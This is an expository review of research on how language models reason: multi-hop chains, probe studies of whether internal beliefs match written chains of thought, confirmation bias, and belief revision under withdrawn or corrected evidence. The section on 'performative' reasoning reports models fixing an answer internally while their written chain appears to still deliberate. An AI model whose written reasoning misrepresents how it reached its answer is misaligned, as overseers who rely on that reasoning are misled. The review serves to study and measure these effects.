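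The smallest Llama-based model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, reasoned fully correctly on 53% of two-hop questions, 16% of three-hop questions and 9% of four-hop questions. If each hop had the same independent chance of success, a model that scored 53% at two hops would score 39% at three and 28% at four. The actual decline was much steeper, perhaps partly because the longer questions were also harder in other ways. A model also has to decide when to stop, which this calculation leaves out.

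These figures reflect unnecessary steps as well as errors, because an answer that uses one extra document does not count as fully correct. On the hardest question set, DeepSeek-R1 often answered correctly even though its reasoning frequently failed to meet this standard. Yadav and colleagues tested models from early 2025, so the rates are probably out of date for the best current models.

### When a premise contradicts the chain

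In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open models rules about meaningless names, such as "If X₀ then X₁", and asked whether a statement was "True", "False" or "Indeterminate". In the first phase, up to 128 rules formed a single chain from a given fact to the statement in question. The second phase had a chain of four rules and up to 128 irrelevant rules. The third had a chain of five rules and an added premise stating that one of the chain's intermediate conclusions was false.

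The researchers counted "True" as the right answer throughout the first two phases and "Indeterminate" throughout the third. A program that always answered "True" would therefore have done very well until the third phase. The table compares it with the models' accuracy at the longest chain, at the largest number of irrelevant rules each model reached, and on contradictions:

| | Long chain | Irrelevant rules | Contradiction |
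|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "True" | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Seven instruction-tuned models | 100% | 80–100% | 0–0.3% |
| Nine reasoning models | 70–100% | 65–100% | 7.5–72.5% |

The instruction-tuned models, which had no special training in long reasoning, look much like the program. They also had only 128 tokens for their answers, too few to write out 128 rules. Models in other experiments could take only about five to eight steps without writing them down, so these small ones probably did not follow the whole chain internally. They may have answered "True" by default, or because the queried name appeared at the end of a rule.

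Most of the reasoning models often answered "Indeterminate" in the third phase, so always answering "True" can't explain the reasoning models' results. This makes their scores on long chains better evidence that they followed the rules, though 20 trials per condition leave wide margins of error. Most of the smaller reasoning models detected the contradiction more often when it came last, but two of the larger ones did better when it came first.

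Islam and colleagues acknowledge that in the third phase they did not instruct the models to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict. In classical logic, anything follows from contradictory premises, so "True" is a defensible answer. A model may have detected the conflict and still answered "True" because the chain led to that answer. A better test would specify how to handle contradictions and include chains with a missing rule, for which "True" is wrong even without a conflict.

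## Do a model's beliefs follow its written reasoning?

A model's chain of thought may not show how it reached its answer. The answer may already be fixed as Bodø when the model writes "Let me work out where Marrow's firm is", or the model may write a sound argument for Bodø and then answer Bergen. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to measure what the model treats as true at points between the question and the final answer.

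### Measuring a belief in mid-reasoning

In forced answering, a researcher cuts off a model's written reasoning and makes it answer at once. Suppose the researcher does this after the model writes "Ilse Marrow founded Tern Labs", before it has mentioned a town, and it answers "Bodø". This shows that the model can work out the answer from the text so far, but it may not have done so before the interruption. The interruption also puts the model in a situation it wouldn't have reached on its own.

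In *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025) cut short a model's chains of thought on logical problems and asked how confident it was in the answer. They wanted to find out which parts of a chain influence the answer and which only make it sound plausible. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* objects that a model could recognise such a check and report a plausible confidence level, whatever its internal state.

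A probe doesn't interrupt the model, but it can learn something that only correlates with the answer. In experiments on Qwen1.5 models, some probes had learned the models' tendency to favour certain answer letters at certain points in the chain, which made beliefs seem to split into two groups and then converge. Training a probe to predict the final answer also mislabels any state from before the model switched to that answer.

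Researchers can also edit the written reasoning, for example by changing "Tern Labs is in Bodø" to "Tern Labs is in Bergen", and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the model used the sentence, but it may only have copied the last town mentioned. If the answer stays the same, the model may have reached it earlier, or it may have corrected the error. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) studied tasks such as commonsense reasoning and found that how much a chain influences the answer doesn't always match how faithfully it reflects the model's actual reasoning.

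### Answers settled before the text shows them

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared probes and forced answers with what another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could learn from the text alone. They tested the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B on multiple-choice questions. Gemini read the written reasoning up to a given point and reported which final answer, if any, the text indicated.

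A simple probe of one token position did little better than chance, so the researchers used a probe with its own attention mechanism, which can combine the internal states from all positions so far.

On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the model's final choice with high accuracy from the start of the chain. The reader could identify that choice only later. On GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the forced answers started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually, as did the reader.

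The researchers quantified this by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose along the chain. In the table, a value near 0 means the internal measure and the reader improved at about the same rate. A high value means the internal states already contained the answer before the text revealed it.

| Model and internal measure | Recall questions | Hard science questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe | 0.417 | 0.012 |
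| DeepSeek-R1, forced answer | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, probe | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, forced answer | 0.334 | 0.185 |

The contrast is clear for DeepSeek-R1 but only about twofold for GPT-OSS, so the gap doesn't always disappear on hard questions. The measure can also miss an answer that the model has but its text doesn't reveal, because the value would be 0 if the probe stayed ahead of the reader by the same amount throughout.

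Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 favoured one option with over 90% confidence, according to a probe, before it wrote anything. It then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same. In contrast, on a question about the programming language Python, the model first favoured the answer for Python 2. At the 38th step it turned to how Python 3 differs, and the text and the probe's reading both switched to another answer.

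Such changes of direction are more common when the model is uncertain. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 chains on the recall questions, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never fell below that. In these chains, 2.0% of steps contained backtracking, a sudden realisation or a reconsideration, compared with 4.5% in the others. The paper's abstract describes these moments as occurring "almost exclusively" in responses with large belief shifts. The twofold difference supports the weaker claim that backtracking is a sign of real uncertainty, but not a reliable one.

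The timing is even less clear. On the recall questions, DeepSeek-R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a large change in the probe's reading as at other times, but this pattern didn't hold on the science questions. In GPT-OSS, the written change of direction tended to come before the change in the probe's reading. These results changed substantially when the researchers used a different number of steps or a different threshold for a large change.

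When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and took the probe's answer, they kept 97% of the model's original performance on the recall questions and saved 68% of the tokens. Most of the written reasoning on those questions therefore had little effect on performance.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used a simple probe to predict a model's final answer from its internal state at the last token before its written reasoning begins. On most of their tasks, the probe scored above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pushing the internal state in the direction the probe had found often changed the answer, so the model was using the information the probe detected.

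### Answers worked out in the text

Arithmetic gives a different picture. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, gave models short problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2; A = ?" The models followed worked examples and wrote out each step, first C = 3, then B = 5, then A = 6. The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable at every token position and layer, and recorded the best accuracy before and after the chain began. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B on problems of this form:

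| Variable | Additions or subtractions needed | Best accuracy before the chain | Best accuracy during the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| A (the answer) | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

Picking a digit at random would be right 10% of the time, so the model had made some progress on the first step while reading the problem, but very little on the rest. Nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters showed the same pattern on two-step problems. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) had concluded in an earlier version of the study that models solve single-step parts before they start writing. In the newer results, probes predicted the answers to such parts in advance with only 29 to 67% accuracy, so the models do this at most some of the time.

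The researchers then used activation patching to check what the answer depends on, copying the states for one equation at a time from a problem with different numbers. States from the later part of the chain often changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer to that of the other problem, while states from the problem statement had little effect. Each step relied mainly on the most recent place where the value it needed appeared. To write "A = 1 + 5", for instance, the model used the line "B = 5" in its own chain rather than the original equation for B.

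### Why the two results can both be right

A model can settle on an answer early only if it can reach that answer without writing. A recall question may take a single retrieval, while a sum with several dependent steps may need more than the model has learned to do in one pass. Kudo and colleagues use this to explain the results of an earlier version of Cox's experiments, in which probes could predict answers about sports before the written reasoning began but struggled on a logical deduction task.

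How difficult a question is also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues ran the same recall questions on smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. In the 671-billion-parameter original, the probe was accurate almost from the start of the chain. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. The same written reasoning can therefore be necessary for a small model but not for a large one. GPT-6 Astra has a greater capacity for latent reasoning, so it might well have the answer to one of Kudo's problems before writing its first step.

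The choice of probe may also account for some of the disagreement. Kudo and colleagues used probes of single token positions, the kind that failed for Boppana and colleagues. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* used the same kind on Gemma 3 27B, with 500 two-option questions from a harder version of MMLU. The probes' accuracy stayed near chance until the last 40 tokens of chains that averaged 260 tokens, and it matched the model's own accuracy only in the last ten. The post suggests that a probe with attention might do better, because a belief may be spread over many positions. The probes' late success is therefore weak evidence that the model had no belief earlier. The arithmetic result is more secure because the patching experiment supports it without using a probe.

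The Qwen1.5 experiments used probes and forced answers to look for a belief that developed along the chain. They tested elementary mathematics on models of up to 14 billion parameters that had no reasoning training. Neither method found such a belief, and forced answers 60 to 80% of the way through were barely more accurate than at the start. But when the researcher restarted a correct chain from a point in the middle, the new version nearly always reached the same answer, except in the smallest model. Restarting the chain could therefore predict the final answer, though the models themselves did not seem able to predict it. This fits the explanation based on difficulty, because without a chain none of these models got more than half of the three-option questions right.

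### Reasoning towards a favoured answer

If a model already favours an answer, the chain may end up defending it. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They took the probabilities that a model gives to the options before any reasoning as its initial belief, and measured the strength of that belief by entropy:

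H = −(1 / log n) Σ p(i) log p(i), summed over the n options.

A low H means a strong belief. With two options at 50% each, H is 1. It falls to 0.47 at 90% and 10%, and to 0.08 at 99% and 1%.

The researchers then looked separately at how the model writes its reasoning and how it uses that reasoning to answer. They studied the writing mainly in Mistral-7B on commonsense questions. When its initial belief was strong, the model wrote shorter chains that concentrated on one answer and gave fewer reasons against the others. Those chains were also more likely to support the answer it initially favoured.

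To study how models use reasoning, Wan and colleagues gave one model a chain written by another. They chose cases in which the chain contained enough information to support an answer, but not the one the reading model favoured. The table shows how often the reading model adopted the chain's answer:

| Reading model and question set | Strong belief | Medium | Weak belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B, CommonsenseQA | 50.0% | 63.6% | 77.6% |
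| Mistral-7B, CommonsenseQA | 51.0% | 71.8% | 83.3% |
| OLMo2-7B, SocialIQA | 41.7% | 42.5% | 56.5% |
| Mistral-7B, SocialIQA | 38.0% | 56.7% | 69.8% |

This shows that initial beliefs matter, but "bias" may be too strong a word for it. A reasoner with good grounds for an answer should need more evidence to give it up, and a chain that contradicts a confident model may well be the one that is wrong. To show bias, one would have to show that the model resists more than its past accuracy justifies. The best evidence for actual harm is that when Mistral-7B was confidently wrong, writing a chain seldom corrected it. (Whether reasoning also makes stated probabilities too extreme is a separate question.)

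Wan and colleagues use the same idea to explain why writing a chain helps more with mathematics than with common sense, where prior beliefs have more influence. On algebra problems, writing a chain raised the three models' accuracy by 13 to 28 percentage points. On CommonsenseQA, Mistral-7B, which had the strongest initial beliefs, lost 2 points, while OLMo2-7B gained 14. In another test, the researchers supplied the facts needed for each question, which should reduce the influence of prior beliefs. The gain from writing a chain roughly doubled for Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B but shrank slightly for OLMo2-7B, so the explanation fits only some of the results. The study also used a single chain per question, so it doesn't cover reasoning models that revise their own steps.

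### A right solution that the model doesn't use

A model's internal states might also contain a better solution than the one it writes. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They saved the model's internal states as it wrote a chain of thought for a problem. They then gave it the same problem with an instruction to output only the answer, and replaced the state at the last position of the prompt with a saved state from a single token and layer of the chain.

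| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a written chain | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Accuracy when told to give only the answer | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| Problems for which at least one saved state led to the right answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

Of the 211 problems in this analysis whose chains Llama got wrong, all but six had at least one saved state that led to the right answer. This is a very generous standard for saying that the model had the solution, because a chain of 100 tokens gives about 1,600 states to try and only one has to succeed. In a typical wrong chain, only 8.1% of the states led to the right answer.

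The researchers also replaced successful states with random vectors of the same length, and only 20.7% of these still led to the right answer, so the content of the states mattered. But this test covered about 65,000 successful states from 100 problems, so random vectors succeeded about 135 times per problem on average. Random vectors might therefore also solve many of the problems by the "at least one" standard.

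What the model wrote after the replacement suggests another explanation, that it started its reasoning again. One problem asks how long 720 grams of food will last three cats that each eat 60 grams twice a day. Llama's original chain left out the number of cats and arrived at 6 days. A state taken from the word "need", near the beginning of that chain, made the model write a new solution that included all three cats and gave the right answer, 2 days.

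The overall figures for Llama fit this. When a replacement led to a full written solution, the answer was right 62.5% of the time. When it led to a bare answer, the answer was right 10.8% of the time, little better than the 8.7% without a replacement. States from the first quarter of the chain also worked more often than those from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0%), although the later ones came after more of the calculation. Most of the useful states probably contained enough to start good reasoning, rather than a finished solution that the model had failed to use. Comparing these results with those of many ordinary attempts at the same problems would show how much the replacements add.

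### Two candidate answers at once

So far, a belief has meant the one answer a model favours. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues tracked two competing answers while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B reasoned (*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, 2026). In one prompt, they attributed to the BBC the claim that the capital of France is New York, then asked for the capital. They had the model describe its own internal states from its reasoning, as Liu and colleagues did with internal states in their study of layer order, and checked whether each description mentioned Paris or New York.

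The share of states that yielded the model's original answer, minus the share that yielded the suggested one, gives a score between −1 and 1. For Gemma, the median score was 0.45 when the prompt suggested no answer and −0.35 when it asserted a false one. The median was −0.22 when the prompt attributed the false claim to an anonymous Reddit post and −0.40 when it cited an encyclopedia. Llama's score shifted in the same directions but stayed positive. In both models, the score tended to favour the answer the model eventually gave.

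To test whether these states influence the answer, the researchers took a state that represented the losing answer and repeatedly added it to the model's internal states during the rest of the reasoning. This shifted the relative scores of the two answers as intended in 66.7 to 85.4% of the factual questions, depending on the model and the direction, against 50% by chance. Even when the scores shifted, the final answer may have stayed the same.

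The score may also partly reflect what the model is writing about. A chain that argues at length against New York could contain many states that yield "New York". Averaging over the whole chain reduces the effect of passing mentions, but it can't fully separate a topic from a belief. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave a comparison with the written text to later work, so their results don't show whether the internal balance changes before or after the text does.

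### Consistency as the context grows

For a chain of thought to be a record of reasoning, each new sentence should change the model's beliefs only in ways that the sentence justifies. This is hard to test with ordinary questions, because a model that gives different answers before and after a piece of text may just be bad at the task. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions in which every option is correct. Because a model can't fail by not knowing the answer, the test can isolate whether its beliefs before and after an addition to the context are consistent, and can distinguish inconsistency from faulty reasoning and from a preference for certain options.

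Size alone didn't make models more consistent. Further training on program code and mathematics did, but models with this training also made more logical errors. Maintaining a belief as the text grows and reasoning correctly from it therefore seem to be partly separate abilities.

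## Do models keep and drop the right conclusions when evidence changes?

New text in a conversation can remove evidence as well as add it. Suppose a user tells a model that Tern Labs is in Bodø and that its office overlooks a Norwegian fjord, and later writes "Ignore what I said about Bodø." The model no longer has a reason to place the firm in Nordland, the county that contains Bodø. It should still place the firm in Norway, because the fjord remark supports that on its own.

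### What rational revision requires

AGM theory is the dominant formal account of how beliefs should change. It is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), the theory represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, which includes everything that follows logically from them. Nobody works out every consequence of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi reads K as what a person is committed to believing. AGM treats belief as all or nothing, whereas other theories model degrees of confidence.

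The theory has three operations. Expansion, written K + p, adds the sentence p and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p and as many other beliefs as necessary to stop p from following. Revision, K * p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it. If p is "Tern Labs is in Bodø" and ¬p is its negation, a user can do three different things to it:

| What the user does | Operation | Beliefs about p afterwards |
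|---|---|---|
| Withdraws p ("Ignore what I said about Bodø") | K ÷ p | Neither p nor ¬p |
| Corrects p ("The firm isn't in Bodø after all") | K * ¬p | Only ¬p |
| Asserts ¬p but leaves p standing | K + ¬p | Both, so any sentence at all follows |

Revision combines the other two operations. To accept p, one first withdraws ¬p and then adds p:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p.

Six basic postulates describe a rational revision. Cn(K) stands for everything that follows from K:

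| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | The new beliefs include all their consequences |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | The new claim is among them |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | They contain nothing beyond what follows from the old beliefs and p |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K * p = K + p | If p doesn't conflict with the old beliefs, all of those stay |
| Consistency | K * p is consistent if p is | Accepting p doesn't produce a contradiction |
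| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, K * p = K * q | Only the content of the claim matters, not its wording |

Philosophers dispute Recovery, one of the postulates for contraction. It requires that withdrawing p and then adding it back restore every original belief: K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. The reader later learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Under Recovery, the reader would have to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter.

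The postulates also don't determine which beliefs to give up. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a subsidy and, separately, that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. Their beliefs logically imply the same things. But if both learn that the party won't support the subsidy, Abe still expects Smith to vote for it and Bob expects her not to.

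A truth maintenance system, which the computer scientist Jon Doyle described in 1979, keeps a record of which beliefs rest on which. For the example of Tern Labs, the record might look like this:

| Belief | Recorded reasons |
|---|---|
| Tern Labs is in Nordland | It is in Bodø |
| Tern Labs is in Norway | It is in Bodø; alternatively, its office overlooks a Norwegian fjord |

When the user withdraws the statement about Bodø, the system deletes that reason from both rows. It then drops the first belief, which has no reason left, and keeps the second, which still has one.

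A language model has no built-in record of this kind. Withdrawing a statement in conversation, unlike editing the weights, leaves the statement in the context, along with any answer the model has based on it. The model has to disregard that statement and work out again what the remaining ones support.

### Losing a reason but keeping the answer

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested whether models keep and drop the right conclusions when a statement is withdrawn. In their simplest task, candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B also has priority. The rule is to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has it, the one with the highest score. The model chooses B. The researchers then withdraw the statement that B has priority and repeat the question. The right answer is still B, because B has the highest score. In a matching case, A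 scores 9 and B scores 7, so withdrawing the statement changes the right answer from B to A.

Ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters almost always chose correctly before the withdrawal. Afterwards, when they had to answer directly, they were right in 93.1% of the cases where the answer should change but only 46.7% of those where it should stay the same. The researchers also adapted three existing tests. One, bAbI, asks where a person is after a series of reported movements. FOLIO and ProofWriter ask whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. In some runs, the models wrote a brief reason before answering again:

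| Task | Before withdrawal | Should stay, direct | Should stay, with reason | Should change, direct | Should change, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

In FOLIO and ProofWriter, whenever the correct answer changes, it changes to "Unknown". A model that answers "Unknown" after every withdrawal would therefore get all of those cases right and all the others wrong, so the 81.3% for FOLIO is weak evidence that models revise well. Many answers in both tasks were also wrong before the withdrawal, so some of the later errors come from a general weakness in logic.

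Individual models differed widely from these averages. In the candidates task, when models answered directly and the answer should stay the same, accuracy was 97.8% for Qwen3-32B, 17.1% for Qwen3-14B and 0.2% for OLMo-3-7B. Writing a reason first raised Qwen3-14B to 97.5%, but Mistral-7B still scored only 9.0% and OLMo-2-7B 13.4%. Without the two OLMo models and Mistral, the average with a written reason is about 95%, so most models fail this simple task only when they have to answer immediately. The logic tasks are harder. Even with a written reason, Qwen3-32B was right on 95.2% of the FOLIO cases where the answer should change but only 62.6% of those where it should stay the same.

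The models' written reasons show some of what goes wrong. In one case, candidate S lost priority but still had the highest score, 837. Gemma 3 12B and 27B stated the rule correctly, then chose X for having "the highest score at 774". They seem to have removed S from the comparison along with its priority. This resembles the tag that suppresses a removed object in every box, although Park and colleagues didn't test for this mechanism. In a ProofWriter case, the models overlooked a second way to derive the conclusion. Llama 3.1 8B found the rule it needed but didn't recognize that the fact required by the rule was still true.

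### Instructions, training and blocked attention

The researchers then gave five of the models more explicit instructions, such as "Keep the previous answer if it is still supported." When the answer should stay the same, instructions to judge from the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for general requests to be accurate.

Fine-tuning the same five models on correct answers after withdrawals helped much more. In the candidates task, it raised accuracy by an average of 44.5 points when the answer should stay. The researchers also tested whether this training helped with the other tasks. The table gives the average change in percentage points:

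| Tested on | Should stay, trained on this task | Should stay, trained on candidates | Should change, trained on this task | Should change, trained on candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI | +31.5 | +5.8 | +44.7 | +5.1 |
| FOLIO | +36.1 | +6.0 | +2.3 | −3.6 |
| ProofWriter | +53.2 | +2.0 | +33.7 | +2.6 |

The models probably learned mostly to handle the withdrawals typical of each task, much as PropMEND learned to propagate particular kinds of fact. Training used only the final answers, so it rewarded any shortcut that produced them.

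To find out what a model relies on when it answers again, the researchers blocked attention from the last token of the prompt to the original evidence, the model's first answer, or both. In the candidates task, when the answer should stay the same, blocking the evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 points and blocking the first answer raised it by 0.9, as one would expect if the models went back to the scores. But in the corresponding FOLIO cases, no block changed average accuracy by more than 0.2 points.

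The models may still have used the premises in FOLIO, because tokens in the withdrawal message and the repeated question could attend to the premises and pass the result to the last token. The blocked and unblocked runs also started from separately generated conversations, so some of the differences between them may not come from the blocking. The test therefore doesn't show whether a model that correctly keeps its answer has reassessed the evidence or merely repeated itself.

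### Updating against holding firm

Earlier work had already found that models good at changing their conclusions tend to be bad at keeping them. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, built a test called Belief-R, which adds premises instead of withdrawing them. The model first reads that if a woman has an essay to finish, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to finish. It should conclude that she will study late. It then reads one of two further premises:

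| New premise | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| If the library stays open, she will study late in the library | She may or may not study late |
| If she has some textbooks to read, she will study late in the library | She will study late |

The researchers tested about 30 models, the strongest of which was GPT-4 Turbo. Their main score averages a model's accuracy on cases where it should change its conclusion and its accuracy on cases where it should keep it. The best models scored only about 50%, and prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning made little difference. A model that never changed its conclusion would also score 50%, because it would get all of the "keep" cases right and all of the "change" cases wrong.

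The expected answers come from a majority vote of human annotators, and the answer about the open library is debatable. The library premise doesn't contradict the first two, so under Vacuity a reasoner who accepts all three should drop nothing. In classical logic, it still follows that she will study late. People hesitate because the new premise suggests that the first had an unstated condition. But the question asks what "necessarily" follows if the premises are true, so a model that keeps its conclusion may be reasoning more strictly than the annotators. The withdrawal tests largely avoid this problem because the remaining premises determine the answer.

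### Revision over several turns

*ReviseQA* (Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, 2025) tests models by adding and removing facts and rules over a conversation, and the model has to reassess its conclusion after each change. Models often failed to stay consistent. However, Park and colleagues point out that ReviseQA removes premises only when the answer should change, so a model never has to recognise that other premises still support a conclusion.

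*DeltaLogic* (Dhanda, 2026) has the same limitation, but it found the opposite error to the one in the candidates task. On 30 problems, Qwen3-1.7B answered 66.7% correctly at first and 46.7% after the premises changed. When its answer should have changed, it kept the old one 60% of the time. Models therefore have no general tendency to drop conclusions too easily or to keep them too long.

*AGM-Bench* (2026) tested seven leading models against the AGM postulates in 2,400 artificial scenarios. All seven usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, as Success and Consistency require. But they systematically violated Inclusion and also changed beliefs unrelated to the new information. So a model can repeat a correction accurately and still get other beliefs wrong, as also happened with edits to the weights.

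The basic AGM postulates concern a single revision, so AGM-Bench adds Darwiche and Pearl's postulates for repeated revisions. Over several revisions, the models both kept information that the scenario had withdrawn and gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models, but their performance fell faster over repeated revisions. Both date from early 2025, so newer reasoning models may not share this weakness.

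Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, give figures for individual models. Their benchmark, BeliefTrack, requires a model to list every hypothesis that still fits the evidence after each turn. In one task, the hypotheses are rules about three numbers. Suppose the possible rules are that the numbers are in ascending order, that their sum is above 10, or that they span a range of at most 5:

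| Evidence | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|
| (3, 8, 1) breaks the hidden rule | Ascending order, small range |
| (−1, 7, 8) obeys it | Ascending order |
| Correction: (3, 8, 1) obeys it after all | Sum above 10 |

The correction rules out ascending order and brings back the sum rule, which the model had been right to exclude. The other task works the same way but uses possible faults in an electrical circuit and instrument readings.

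BeliefTrack counts three kinds of failure. In a failed stay, the model gets the list wrong after new evidence that should leave it unchanged. In a failed update, it gets the list wrong after a correction. In a failed isolation, an irrelevant remark, such as praise for a wrong hypothesis, spoils a list that the model otherwise gets right. The table gives failure rates before and after reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for accurate lists:

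| Model | Rules: stay | Rules: update | Rules: isolation | Circuits: stay | Circuits: update | Circuits: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | 98% | 97% | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Trained on rules | 0% | 2% | 20% | 6% | 28% | 35% |
| Trained on circuits | 42% | 74% | 57% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 60% | 84% | 43% | 63% | 95% |
| Trained on rules | 6% | 8% | 19% | 20% | 21% | 35% |
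| Trained on circuits | 31% | 34% | 42% | 12% | 16% | 16% |

The researchers used a strict standard for these rates, running each case three times and counting it as a failure if any run failed. If the runs were independent, a rate of 47% would mean that about 19% of single runs failed. Larger models also made errors in a pilot study with 135 rule problems that included irrelevant remarks. The error rate was 20.0% for GPT-5.2, 31.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 46.7% for Qwen3.5-Plus.

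The reward for a list Ŝ, when the right list is S, was the number of hypotheses in both lists divided by the number in at least one of them:

R = |Ŝ ∩ S| / |Ŝ ∪ S|.

If the correct list contains only the sum rule and the model also lists ascending order, R is 1/2. This partial credit worked better overall than rewarding only perfect lists. Training on one task also helped with the other, and it reduced isolation failures even though the training data contained no irrelevant remarks.

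The transfer was much stronger than in Park and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment. One likely reason is that the two BeliefTrack tasks need the same procedure, checking every hypothesis against all the valid evidence, while the withdrawal tasks have less in common. The training methods also differed, so the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning itself transfers better.

Xu and colleagues also took the average difference between the internal states of trained and untrained models and added it to the untrained model's states. On the rule task, this cut the three failure rates by 49 to 92%, but they chose the layer and strength of the change using the same examples. When they kept the same settings for the circuit task, the rates fell by 13 to 24%, which is probably a fairer estimate.

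### Is the model answering a different question?

Models may sometimes appear to fail at revising their conclusions because they misread the task. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) found a clear case of this in a simpler test. It gave ten open models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. With "believe" and three similar expressions, the models were right only 48.3% of the time when X was false. Telling them not to fact-check raised this to 80.7%, and telling them to fact-check lowered it to 37.2%. In *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* (2026), a version of the study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, telling nine models not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 51% to 88%.

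The models could therefore answer the question, but they often answered whether X was true instead. When they checked the facts in their written reasoning, their accuracy on false claims was 25.1%, compared with 75.8% when they didn't. The effect also reversed with "I seriously doubt that X", where accuracy was 14 points lower for true claims than for false ones. A model that checks the facts would tend to make this mistake, since doubting a true claim looks wrong.

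Reducing attention to the claim itself raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on false claims from 59% to 71%. Its accuracy at recognising them as false fell only from 83% to 80%, so the gain didn't come just from answering yes more often. The other nine models showed smaller, mixed or no effects.

The questions in this study were about what a user believes, not what follows from changed evidence, so its result doesn't transfer directly to the revision tests. It does suggest a way to check whether misreading explains the failures in those tests, because a clear instruction should remove most of a failure that comes from misreading. In the withdrawal tests, explicit instructions helped by only about 3 points, but none of them ruled out the misreading that withdrawing a candidate's priority also disqualifies the candidate. A better test would tell the model that B is still eligible.

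Another possible misreading appeared in ProofWriter, where Qwen3-32B wrote that a statement "cannot be derived" and then answered "False" instead of "Unknown". Some logic systems treat any statement that can't be derived as false. The prompt offered "Unknown" as an answer without defining how it differed from "False".

Misreading is a much weaker explanation for the BeliefTrack failures. The standard prompt already states that a corrected result replaces the old one and asks for the rules that fit all the current evidence. When a longer prompt added that a correction can bring back hypotheses the model had excluded, Qwen3.5-9B's rate of failed updates on the rule task rose from 60% to 69%. Reinforcement learning on that task reduced the rate to 8%.

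## Do models update their probabilities consistently, and act on them?

Most evidence doesn't prove or refute a claim but makes it more or less likely. If Tern Labs rents an office in Bergen, it may be about to move there, or it may only be opening a branch. A model that reads about the office should become more confident that the firm will move, and Bayes' rule says by how much:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

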